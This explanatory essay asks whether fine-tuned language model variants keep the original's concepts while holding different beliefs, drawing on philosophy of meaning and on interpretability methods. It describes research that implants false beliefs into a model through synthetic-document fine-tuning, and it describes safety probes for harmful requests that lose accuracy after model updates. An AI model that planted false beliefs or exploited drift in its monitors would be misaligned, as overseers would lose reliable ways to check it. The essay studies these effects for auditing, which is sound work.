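# Whether language models that hold different beliefs share the same concepts

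## What does it mean for two versions of a model to share a concept but differ in belief?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A single model usually has many versions, because its developers train it further to make a chat assistant or a specialist in mathematics, and other people adapt it for their own purposes. Different versions, or the same version in different conversations, can disagree about the world. Philosophers have long asked whether two people who disagree hold different opinions about one thing or are thinking about two things under one name. For language models, the similar question is partly empirical, because researchers can compare what happens inside them.

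A model that correctly believes gravity weakens with the square of distance can be trained to believe that it weakens with the cube. At twice the distance, the pull would then be an eighth as strong instead of a quarter. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted this and other false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, by synthetic document fine-tuning. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treat it as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The resulting variant used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets.

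Perhaps the original and the variant have the same concept of gravity and differ only about the exponent. But perhaps the inverse-square law is so essential to the original model's concept of gravity that a model without it has a different concept and only uses the same word. In that case the two models do not contradict each other, just as two people do not when one says that banks close at five and the other says that the banks of a river are muddy.

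### Concepts, beliefs and words

A concept is what a thinker needs to think about a kind of thing. To believe something is to take a claim to be true, and claims are made up of concepts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) starts from a standard philosophical view on which the claim that the Golden Gate Bridge is large contains the concept of that bridge and the concept of being large. Besides believing a claim, a thinker can hope that it is true or merely suppose it. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is therefore not enough to determine what the system represents or what attitude it takes. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

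The original model needs the concept of an inverse cube law in order to reject one. It seems to already have every concept that the variant's claim requires, which suggests that the two models differ only in belief. But the concept of gravity might have changed even though the word is the same, and theories of what makes two concepts the same differ on whether giving up the inverse square law would be enough to change it.

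Words don't correspond one-to-one with concepts. "Cheese" and "fromage" express one concept, while "bank" expresses at least two. Chalmers notes that one well-known method of locating and editing facts inside a model treats "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, so the method seems to pick out words rather than concepts. Different concepts can refer to the same thing. A person could think of gravity as *what makes apples fall* and also as *what keeps the Moon in orbit*, and seriously wonder whether these are the same. Two thinkers can also be alike internally and refer to different things. In a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975, a person on Earth has a twin on a planet where another liquid takes the place of water. The person on Earth uses "water" to refer to H₂O, and the twin uses it to refer to the other liquid. If Putnam is right, nobody can determine what a model's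 words refer to by examining only the model's internals. This is less of a worry for the original model and its variant, because they share nearly all of their training text and therefore whatever link to the world that text provides.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish concepts from beliefs by how the network represents them. On their account, a model has something like a concept when one internal representation brings together the many ways a thing can appear in text, across phrasings and languages. It grasps a fact when it has learned a connection between such representations, for instance between Michael Jordan and *basketball player*. Two versions of a model would then share the concept of gravity but differ in belief if training left the representation of gravity intact and changed its connection from the square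 law to the cube law. Meaning holists, who think a concept depends on its relations to very many others, will doubt that training can change the connection without also changing the concepts it connects.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that one cannot ask a simple chatbot whether the pot is full of water. He thinks the word "belief" needs less caution as systems gain images and other ways of finding things out. Chalmers offers less loaded substitutes, such as "models" and "probabilities". Applied to a language model, "belief" is best taken as shorthand for what the model asserts, reasons from and internally registers as true. These can conflict. The gravity variant applied the cube law in physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. It is therefore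 debatable whether such a variant has changed its belief at all.

### Variants, instances and characters

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which stay fixed while it runs. The Llama model above has about 70 billion of them. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way from input to output. For each token (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a list of activations called a vector, which has 4,096 entries in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Chalmers locates standing beliefs, the sort a person keeps while asleep, in the weights, and the judgements active at a given moment in the activations.

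Fine-tuning resumes the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of text, producing a variant with somewhat different weights. To save effort, many people leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of added weight updates. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a large table of weights *W* receives a correction *BA*, the product of two thin tables, and the network computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, meaning that *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the correction needs only 131,072, less than one per cent as many. Slocum and colleagues made the gravity variant with LoRA, so it consists of the original model plus a small addition. That addition can still have large effects because it acts on every token the model processes.

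An instance is one run of a model on one context, such as a single conversation. Two instances of the same model share every weight and differ only in their context, and therefore in their activations. A user can write the inverse cube law into one instance's prompt and get answers that follow it, while another instance keeps using the inverse square law. Two variants of a model have different weights, so they can answer the same prompt differently.

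How firmly a model holds a belief depends partly on whether the belief came from a prompt or from training. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, models often gave up prompted beliefs when a second model argued against them, but mostly kept trained beliefs, except for some of the most blatant falsehoods. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an intermediate method, which trains a model to believe whatever facts its prompt lists. This worked better than prompting alone, but when challenged, the model still gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs fine-tuned into its weights.

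A model can also play a character, such as a lecturer from a universe with other physics. An instance in that role might defend the cube law at length, although it would still give the square law out of character. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats the model as a simulator that generates such characters. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and defends realism about characters, arguing that their minds emerge as user and model each try to predict the other. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the partner in a conversation is a virtual entity tied to that conversation's thread, with "quasi-beliefs" of its own, rather than the abstract model or a piece of running hardware. These accounts disagree about who holds the beliefs, but whichever is right, a line spoken in character is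 weak evidence about what the underlying variant takes to be true.

### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who compare the internals of models mostly compare activations. An activation is a vector, and a vector of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A direction is a line in that space along which some property appears to vary. Beckmann and Queloz liken directions to sliders. The furrier the animal in the text, the further the activation lies along the line for furriness. The idea that models encode properties this way is a working hypothesis with a good deal of support. Researchers can also shift a model's output towards a property by adding a vector along its direction, called a steering vector, to the activations.

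A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the usual formula for its score, *w · x + b*, where *x* is the activation, *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length and *b* is a fixed offset. To compute the score, one multiplies each entry of *x* by the matching entry of *w*, then adds the products and *b*. Suppose activations had only three entries and a truth probe had *w* = (1, −1, 0.5) and *b* = −0.5. For the sentence "gravity weakens with the square of distance", the original model computes the activation (2, 1, 1). The score is 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which the standard conversion turns into a 73% probability of "true". For the same sentence with "cube" in place of "square", the activation is (1, 2, 1) and the score is 1 − 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which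 converts to 27%.

Suppose that the same probe, applied to the variant, gives −1 for the square sentence and 1 for the cube sentence. A changed belief would produce these scores, but so would fine-tuning that swapped the roles of the first two entries at that layer and left every belief alone. Scoring other statements would reveal a swap. If "Paris is the capital of France" gives (3, 1, 1) in the original, it scores 2. After the swap, it gives (1, 3, 1) and scores −2. Nobody trained the variant to doubt anything about Paris, so the sensible conclusion is that the probe has stopped working.

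Real probes learn *w* and *b* from labelled examples. Slocum and colleagues trained their truth probes on 200 general-knowledge questions with right and wrong answers, using activations from the edited model itself, which avoids the problem of swapped entries. But a good score still shows only a correlation. The probes that Tsatsos trained to detect harmful requests also flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, so they were partly detecting how harmful a prompt sounds. Interventions, which change a model's activations and test the effect, give stronger evidence. Chalmers describes a network that had learned the board game Othello. When researchers altered its activations from "black tile on e4" to "white tile on e4", its moves changed to suit a white tile.

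A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that researchers did not think to look for, which a probe cannot. It is a second network that translates an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers and then rebuilds the vector from that list. A penalty during training keeps almost every entry in the list at zero. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the model, which researchers interpret by looking at the texts that make the entry large. A direction found and interpreted in this way is called a feature. The largest autoencoder that researchers at Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, with around 100 active at a time. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers amplified it, the model brought conversations on any topic back to the bridge.

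Features are not necessarily concepts. Just under half of the entries in that autoencoder seemed interpretable, and Claude itself interpreted them. One entry was active when the model was sycophantic, but as Chalmers observes, a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Beckmann and Queloz add that researchers still debate whether sparse autoencoders recover the features a model really uses.

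### Why the answer matters

Probes, feature labels and steering vectors take work to make, so developers and auditors want to keep using them when the model changes. That is safe only if the new version's representations still mean what the original's did.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two open models to detect four things, including harmful requests and personal information, then froze the probes and ran them on updated versions of the same models. Duan measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). After LoRA fine-tuning, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in about 43% of cases, and in nearly 14% it ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. The results were almost the same whether the adapter was merged into the weights or run alongside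 them. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision and is meant to preserve behaviour, lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning for refusals.

When a probe failed in Duan's tests, the variant had usually kept the distinction. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a further test, a fitted map from the new activations back to the old ones repaired all 111 cases that needed repair, without using any labels. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a more severe drift, in which probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. A fitted map that could rotate, stretch and shift the activations restored these probes too. But in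 a collapse described in the same paper, even newly trained probes failed, because the information was gone.

A probe can still work after a model's activations move. Tsatsos applied probes for harmful requests to successors of four base models and found that the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, while AUC on the main test changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A probe's score depends only on the activation's position along *w*, so an activation can move far at right angles to *w* without changing the score. These results conflict with Duan's less than they seem to, because Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe look-alikes such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and the XSTest probe was also the most robust in Duan's study. It had a large drop in 8% of cases across all updates, compared with 57% for the personal information probe. The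 dataset cannot be the whole explanation, since *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* found stale probes on XSTest as well.

Steering vectors partly transfer between models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained on instruction-tuned models to improve mathematical reasoning were applied to the corresponding base models. They gave 28% to 38% of the gain that the base models' own vectors gave. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a fitted linear map to move vectors that control the language of the reply from a smaller model to a larger one. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Galichin and colleagues, whose work Tsatsos summarises, found that a base model's features stay relevant in its chat version but activate in different patterns, so a label written for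 a feature in the base model may describe it poorly in the chat version.

In the probe experiments, the researchers could check an old probe against labels, because whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on which model reads it. An auditor has no such labels for the sentence about gravity, because whether the variant believes it is what the auditor is trying to find out. The auditor can calibrate a truth probe on statements that both models presumably still accept, such as the one about Paris, and then assume that the same direction represents truth about gravity. That assumption may fail if the training changed the concept of gravity along with the law, and the probe could then misread the variant's belief about gravity even if it works on the statement about Paris.

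## When do two thinkers who disagree still have the same concept?

If the original model and the gravity variant really disagree, one must accept a claim that the other rejects, and both need the concepts in that claim.

The same goes for one thinker at two times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the example of someone who used to believe that dogs are good pets and now believes they are not. This person has changed their mind only if they now reject the same claim they used to accept. If dropping the belief had also changed what they meant by "dog", they could not truthfully say they had been wrong about dogs.

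A theory of concepts must therefore allow people to keep a concept when at least some of their beliefs involving it change. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for decades that concepts must be shareable in this way. Ordinary explanations of behaviour also depend on this. Thirsty people reach for a glass because they believe there is water in it. That explanation could not apply to many different people if only those with identical opinions could share the belief.

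A theory that lets thinkers share a concept despite disagreeing can be too permissive. If a concept survived any change at all, a model retrained to use "gravity" only for a brand of shoes would still have beliefs about gravity, nearly all of them false. Most theories therefore identify a concept by something that can stay fixed through ordinary changes of opinion but not through a change like that one. Proposals include what the concept refers to, its role in reasoning, and its origin.

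### Same reference

Perhaps two thinkers share the concept of gravity whenever both are thinking about gravity, however much they disagree about it. This requires that a thinker can think about something while being badly wrong about it. Many philosophers used to hold that a name refers to whatever best fits the speaker's beliefs, which leaves little room for such errors. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued against that view in the 1970s.

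*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) illustrates the attack with Luke, a logic student. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel actually proved this, so Luke's only substantive belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. Yet when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. Externalists, who hold that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's mind, explain this by the history of the name: Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

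The physical world also helps determine what a word refers to. Putnam's twins have matching beliefs about "water", but they use the word to refer to different liquids because the liquids around them differ. Experts can also settle what a word refers to. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they defer to people who can.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the argument from words to beliefs. A patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, he gives up that belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body, who has heard and spoken the same words, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for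 other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. There the patient has no word that means arthritis, and Burge concludes that he has no beliefs about arthritis either, so what he believes depends partly on his community. Putnam had concluded that meanings are not in the head. According to the review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge thinks they are in the head, but that the outside world partly determines which meanings they are.

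By this criterion the gravity variant has the same concept as the original model, along with a false belief. Nearly all the text from which it learned to use "gravity" comes from people who were writing about gravity. A language model generated the 40,000 documents that taught the variant the cube law, but that model had learned the word from human text, so the documents' use of "gravity" also traces back to gravity. They are therefore not a second community like the imagined doctors, who use "arthritis" more broadly.

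Michael McKinsey has questioned whether the arthritis case shows that beliefs depend on the community. The patient might instead have a private notion that covers thighs as well as joints, and be wrong only about which word expresses it. The best evidence against this is that he accepts the doctor's correction, whereas someone with a private notion would say that he had meant something else. The gravity variant's trained beliefs, by contrast, mostly survived argument in the tests by Slocum and colleagues. That does not show that the variant means something else by "gravity", since a person who defends a crank theory of gravity against physicists is still talking about gravity.

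A more serious objection is that shared reference is too coarse a test, since different concepts can pick out the same thing, as "morning star" and "evening star" both pick out Venus. Concepts can also lack a referent. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) gives the example of a perpetual motion machine, which people understand although none could exist. An externalist can answer that sharing a concept requires thinking of the thing in the same way and, where there is something to refer to, referring to the same thing. For the gravity pair, shared reference would be enough to make the cube law a mistake about gravity, but training could still have changed how the variant thinks of gravity.

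### Same conceptual role

Gilbert Harman and Ned Block identified a concept with its conceptual role, the part it plays in inference and judgement. Piantadosi and Hill borrow an example from Block, the equation *f* = *ma* (force equals mass times acceleration). The equation does not exactly define any of its terms, but someone who understands it knows how the three are related and can think with them without knowing what they ultimately are.

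Gravity's role in the original model's reasoning includes the inference from "nothing is holding the apple up" to "the apple will fall", as well as inferences that depend on the exponent in the law of gravity. Under the inverse square law, a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth takes eight years to orbit. Under an inverse cube law it would take sixteen, and a slight nudge would send it spiralling inwards or outwards. A variant that reasoned consistently from the cube law would draw the same conclusions as the original about apples but different ones about planets.

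To tell whether this is the same role, we need a way to compare roles across two systems. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport (2002) proposes that two items play the same role when both systems are instances of a common pattern and both items map to the same place in it. We can map the variant's "gravity" to the original's "gravity", "mass" to "mass", "orbit" to "orbit" and so on. The patterns then agree except where the exponent matters.

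If every inference a thinker makes about gravity helps determine their concept of it, the two models have different concepts, and anyone who changes their mind about gravity changes their concept too. This is how conceptual role theories lead to meaning holism and conflict with the requirement that concepts be shareable. Most defenders either require only that the roles be similar or hold that only some inferences belong to the concept, in which case they have to say which ones. The history of physics suggests that the inverse-square law is not one of them. People had thoughts about gravity long before Newton published the law in 1687, and physicists went on thinking about it after Einstein's theory made the law an approximation. If the concept had changed both times, it would be hard to say that Einstein corrected Newton.

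These writers disagree even about the standard example, the discovery that water is H₂O. Piantadosi and Hill hold that it enlarged the network of concepts around "water" and even revised what the word refers to, although the word had some meaning all along. Mandelkern and Linzen think it is obviously wrong to say that the word changed its meaning. They hold that scientists simply learned something about water.

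The usual counterexample to the view that conceptual role determines meaning is Putnam's pair of twins, who make all the same inferences with "water" but refer to different liquids. Block responded by splitting meaning into two factors, a role inside the thinker and a relation to the world. Harman extended the role itself to include what the thinker perceives and does. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a word's role that matters only for some concepts. The twins' difference in reference does not arise between the two models, because their words have the same history. But the choice between reference and role affects where an investigator should look. For Piantadosi and Hill, only the relations among a model's internal states can settle what it means, not its training data or architecture. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever set out the Kripkean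 view that what "Paris" refers to depends on the history of the name, not on how a network computes with it.

### Same origin

Some philosophers think history determines whether two words or concepts are the same, as well as what they refer to. David Kaplan argued in "Words" (1990) that two utterances are uses of the same word if they descend from a common source through a chain of repetitions. On his view, someone who tries to repeat a name and gets it wrong has still used that name, while two people called David have different names that sound alike. Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye proposed a similar view of concepts, called originalism, in *Seven Puzzles of Thought* (2012). They hold that a concept begins when a thinker introduces it, and that later uses continue it by drawing on earlier ones, whether the thinker's own or other people's. Two thinkers have the same concept if their uses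 trace back to the same introduction.

Originalism easily allows for disagreement, because changing a belief doesn't change where a concept came from. It also distinguishes the concept of the morning star from that of the evening star, since people introduced them separately. And it implies that the gravity variant has the same concept as the original model, because nothing in the training introduced a new one.

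The difficulty for originalism is that a concept may drift far from its origin. Gareth Evans's example was "Madagascar", which apparently named part of the African mainland until travellers misunderstood it and applied it to the island. An originalist can say that origin determines which concept a thinker has but not what it refers to, so the same concept can change its reference. But then two people could share a concept while one is talking about the mainland and the other about the island, so sharing a concept would no longer guarantee that they have a common claim to disagree about.

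For an originalist, a variant of a language model can inherit the original's weights without inheriting its concepts, because sharing a concept depends on a history of use and weights can stop doing what they once did. The gravity variant may look like an ideal case for originalism, since it contains every weight of the original plus a small addition, and whatever represented gravity in the original is still physically there. But suppose someone copies a model and trains the copy so heavily that nothing in its computation draws on the old representation of gravity. The copy descends from the original but has lost the concept, much as an adult can lose a language they spoke as a small child. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a related point about copying texts. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has the book's meaning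 partly because the machine did not garble the text, and a careless enough copy by hand would lose that meaning.

Two models can also share a concept without inheriting weights from a common ancestor. If different companies train models from scratch on the same web pages, both models' uses of "gravity" trace back through those pages to the same people. If reading a text can pass on a concept, both models may have received the same one. Inheriting weights is more like remembering than like learning from someone else, so there is good reason to expect that a variant of a model keeps the original's concepts. But it keeps a concept only if it still uses what it inherited, and we can't determine that from its ancestry alone.

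### Working out belief and meaning together

Donald Davidson held that an interpreter has to work out what a speaker means and believes at the same time. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he imagined that he and a companion watch a ketch sail past, and the companion admires the handsome "yawl". Both kinds of boat have a smaller mast behind the main one, in slightly different positions. The companion may have misjudged where the mast stands, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. The remark fits both explanations, so an interpreter can keep the ordinary meaning of "yawl" only by ascribing a false belief to the companion.

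The same choice arises when the variant asserts that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. If "gravity" has its ordinary meaning, the sentence expresses a false belief. But the tidal force, which is the difference between the Moon's pull on the near and far sides of the Earth, does weaken roughly with the cube of distance, so the sentence would be true if the variant used "gravity" for that force. Deciding between these interpretations requires looking at other sentences the variant produces. For example, a model that uses "gravity" for the tidal force should not say that gravity makes apples fall.

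Davidson argued that interpreters must assume a speaker's beliefs are mostly true by the interpreter's own standards, because otherwise the speaker's words could mean anything. He concluded that people can disagree about something only if they agree about much else. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he questioned whether some of the ancients really believed that the earth was flat. He doubted that they were thinking about the earth if they shared hardly any of our beliefs about it.

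The gravity variant agrees with the original about apples, the Moon, masses and almost everything else, so an interpreter of this kind would say it has the same concept and one false belief. The variant also rejected the cube law when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated it. This suggests that its word "gravity" has not changed meaning, because the text would have been correct if the word meant the tidal force.

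Luke seems at first to be a problem for Davidson. His one substantive belief about "Peano" is false of Peano and true of Gödel, so an interpreter who wanted to make him right would take him to be talking about Gödel. Davidson can reply that the agreement he requires extends over a speaker's whole language. Luke agrees with everyone else about what a proof is, what a person is and how names work, and given that agreement, it makes sense to interpret him as mistaken about Peano. Davidson also later gave more weight to the causes of a speaker's beliefs, which brings him closer to the externalists. He did not say how many errors a speaker can make before they are no longer talking about the same thing, and it is hard to see how he could, since beliefs can't be counted.

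### Do a model's words mean anything?

All of this assumes that models have concepts with some content, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. It is actually the kind of bat used in sport. Most people would judge that she said something false, even though her sentence has a true reading that is obvious to everyone else, so her intention must rule out that reading. The intention need not be conscious or articulate. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal that explains why she said "bat".

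Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing comparable. It receives tokens, which often do not match units of meaning, and "bat" enters as the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. Nothing in the input indicates that the vectors encode language rather than brain scans or protein sequences. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. Readers supply the meaning of its output, as they might if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning. If they are right, neither model has a concept of gravity, and strictly speaking the models have no beliefs about it that could differ.

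The point about "bat" applies only to the first step of the computation. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each layer then updates every token's vector using the surrounding words. By the later layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves can have quite different activations from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. Millière and Buckner also warn that training a model to predict tokens does not show that predicting tokens is all it does. What it represents depends on the model that training produces. According to Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman argues that some states of language models represent things, but leaves open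 whether these representations are concepts or beliefs. This argument weakens the case that models lack what meaning requires, but it does not establish that they have intentions.

Mandelkern and Linzen suggest how a model's words could refer to things the model has had no contact with. Ants that trace a sentence about Peano have no connection to him, but Luke, who read such a sentence, is connected to Peano through it. A model trained on the sentence Luke read receives text with the same history. Whether the model refers to Peano when it uses his name depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses the name, and Mandelkern and Linzen admit they have no decisive argument that it does.

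Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Kripke himself required speakers to intend to use a name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention, so their use of the name doesn't refer to Napoleon. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but only a very light one, which a small child can have without being able to describe it. They leave open whether a model could have one. Millière and Buckner report two arguments that reference can be passed on without the intention. Koch argues that a model's design takes its place, because developers build models to continue the patterns in their training text. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition alone can pass on reference. These proposals have trouble explaining names that a model makes up, such as names for parts of a picture it has drawn in text characters, because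 there is no earlier use to borrow from. The gravity pair avoids this problem because "gravity" is an old word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language looks exactly like English but has very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. They use this case to argue against the idea that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. An externalist about reference can accept the case fairly easily, because it repeats Putnam's thought experiment with models instead of people.

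Piantadosi and Hill argue that language models can capture meaning because meaning depends on conceptual role, the way a concept connects to others. Nobody has considered every possible postage stamp, but people could recognise even a microscopic or glass one by its connection with paying, letters and delivery. On this account, a model that has learned those connections from text has learned an important part of the meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that different things can share the same pattern of connections, so the pattern does not determine what is being connected. For example, an electrical switch can follow the logical rules for "and", with high and low voltage in place of true and false, without meaning "and". Millière and Buckner add that Block's version of the theory required a role that runs from sensory input to behaviour, which models lack in any straightforward sense.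 They also think it is unclear whether statistical correlations amount to inferences at all.

The objection about the switch is strong against the view that role alone provides content. It is weaker against a view that combines role with inherited reference, because the history of the words can then select among the interpretations that role leaves open. The objection also matters less for comparing two models than for deciding whether either of them means anything. Even if all their meaning is ersatz, a reader who has interpreted "gravity" in the original model still has to decide whether that interpretation fits the word in the variant.

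### Three variants compared

If models do have concepts, we can compare the original with three variants. The first is the gravity variant. The second has learned many falsehoods about gravity, for instance that it repels, acts only on metals and stops at night. The third is well informed about the tidal force but calls it "gravity", and it has another word for gravity. The table shows whether, under each criterion, a variant's word "gravity" still expresses the original's concept.

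| Criterion | One false belief | Many false beliefs | Word used for the tidal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reference | Yes | Yes, while its use of the word still goes back to gravity | No |
| Same conceptual role, every inference counting | No | No | No |
| Same conceptual role, only some inferences counting | Yes, if the square law is not among them | Doubtful, and no if most of those inferences are gone | No |
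| Same origin | Yes | Yes, if the variant still uses what it inherited | No if the training introduced a new concept; yes if the old one drifted |
| Davidson's interpreter | Yes | Less and less clear as the errors mount | No, because the tidal reading makes most of its statements true |

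## Do fine-tuned variants keep the internal representations of the original model?

If a concept depends on its origin or its role in reasoning, a variant keeps the original's concept only if it still uses the representations it inherited. Researchers test this by looking for parts of the variant's activations that correspond to parts of the original's. This is easier for the gravity variant because its layers line up with the original's and its activations have the same number of entries. But entries in the same position may play different parts in the two models, as in the example of the swapped entries.

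### How a crosscoder compares two models

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024 for comparing models such as an original and its fine-tuned variant. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from the same layer of both models as they read the same text. From each pair of activations, it computes a single sparse list of numbers, called the code, with one number for each feature. To rebuild a model's activation, it multiplies each number in the code by the feature's decoder vector for that model and adds up the results. Each feature therefore has one level of activity on a given text, but its own direction in each model.

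If a feature helps to rebuild only one model's activations, training tends to shrink its decoder vector for the other model towards zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, measure this with the relative decoder norm. For an original model and a fine-tuned variant, it is

R = |d_orig| / (|d_orig| + |d_ft|)

where |d_orig| and |d_ft| are the lengths of the feature's two decoder vectors. A value of about 0.5 marks a shared feature. A value near 1 marks a feature specific to the original, and a value near 0 marks one specific to the variant.

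Suppose activations had only two entries, and a base model and its chat version are both given the prompt "Explain why apples fall". Feature 1, which responds to falling objects, has an activity of 2, and feature 2, which responds to requests that an assistant should answer, has an activity of 1. In the base model, their decoder vectors are (3, 4) and (0, 1), so the crosscoder rebuilds the activation as 2 × (3, 4) + 1 × (0, 1) = (6, 9). In the chat version, the vectors are (4, 3) and (0, 9), so the result is 2 × (4, 3) + 1 × (0, 9) = (8, 15). Feature 1's vectors both have length 5, so R = 5/(5 + 5) = 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. Feature 2's vectors have lengths 1 and 9, so R = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 and the feature belongs almost entirely to the chat version.

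R compares only lengths. Researchers compare directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The two vectors for feature 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.96, an angle of about 16°. If the chat version's vector were (−3, −4) instead, R would still be 0.5 even though the two vectors would point in opposite directions.

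In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models of different designs from scratch and compared them with a crosscoder. Many features were classed as shared because their decoder vectors had similar lengths in both models, yet the two vectors were almost at right angles, and some pairs were nearly opposite. The risk of such a mismatch is smaller for a variant that starts from the original's weights, but a relative length of 0.5 still doesn't show that the vectors point the same way, so their directions need to be checked too.

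### What chat training adds to a base model

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders with 73,728 features to compare Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with its chat version. Their measure of specificity differs slightly from R and is high when R is low. Their cutoffs convert to an R below about 0.17 for chat-only features and between about 0.44 and 0.56 for shared features.

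An initial analysis using the training objective from Anthropic's work classified 3,176 features as chat-only, 1,437 as base-only and 53,569 as shared. Most of the features classified as chat-only turned out to be present in the base model too.

The objective caused this error in two ways. First, it penalizes each active feature in proportion to its activity times the combined length of its decoder vectors. If a feature contributes only a little to the base model, shrinking its base vector to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The feature then looks chat-only because its contribution to the base model has moved into the reconstruction error. Second, the objective has the same value for one shared feature as for two one-sided ones. In the example above, the penalty for feature 1 is 2 × (5 + 5) = 20. The crosscoder could replace it with one feature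 that has a vector only in the base model and another that has a vector only in the chat version. Their total penalty would be 2 × 5 + 2 × 5 = 20 and they would reconstruct both activations equally well, so a representation that both models have would appear as two model-specific ones.

To find such cases, Minder and colleagues measured how well each chat-only feature's direction explained the base model's activations. They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations across a batch of texts, 100 per text on average, and sets the rest to zero instead of penalising length. A shared feature uses one of these places where two one-sided features would use two, so training favours the shared feature.

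The new crosscoder found 62,373 shared features, about 85% of the dictionary, along with 134 chat-only features and 5 base-only ones. The remaining features fell outside the ranges for all three categories. Most of the chat-only features passed the test for being specific to the chat model.

Several of the features concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes about race or gender, and a third to text in which the model has already refused. Others respond to questions about the model's own experiences, to false statements by the user, to jokes and to the requested length of an answer. About 40% of the features are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. When the researchers amplified the feature for harmful requests and a user asked how to make cheese, the chat model said it could not provide instructions,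 then gave some.

These features account for a good part of the difference in behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 most chat-specific features from the second crosscoder and split them into a more specific half and a less specific half. They added each half's contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. At the start of the reply, adding the more specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, while adding the less specific half closed 6%.

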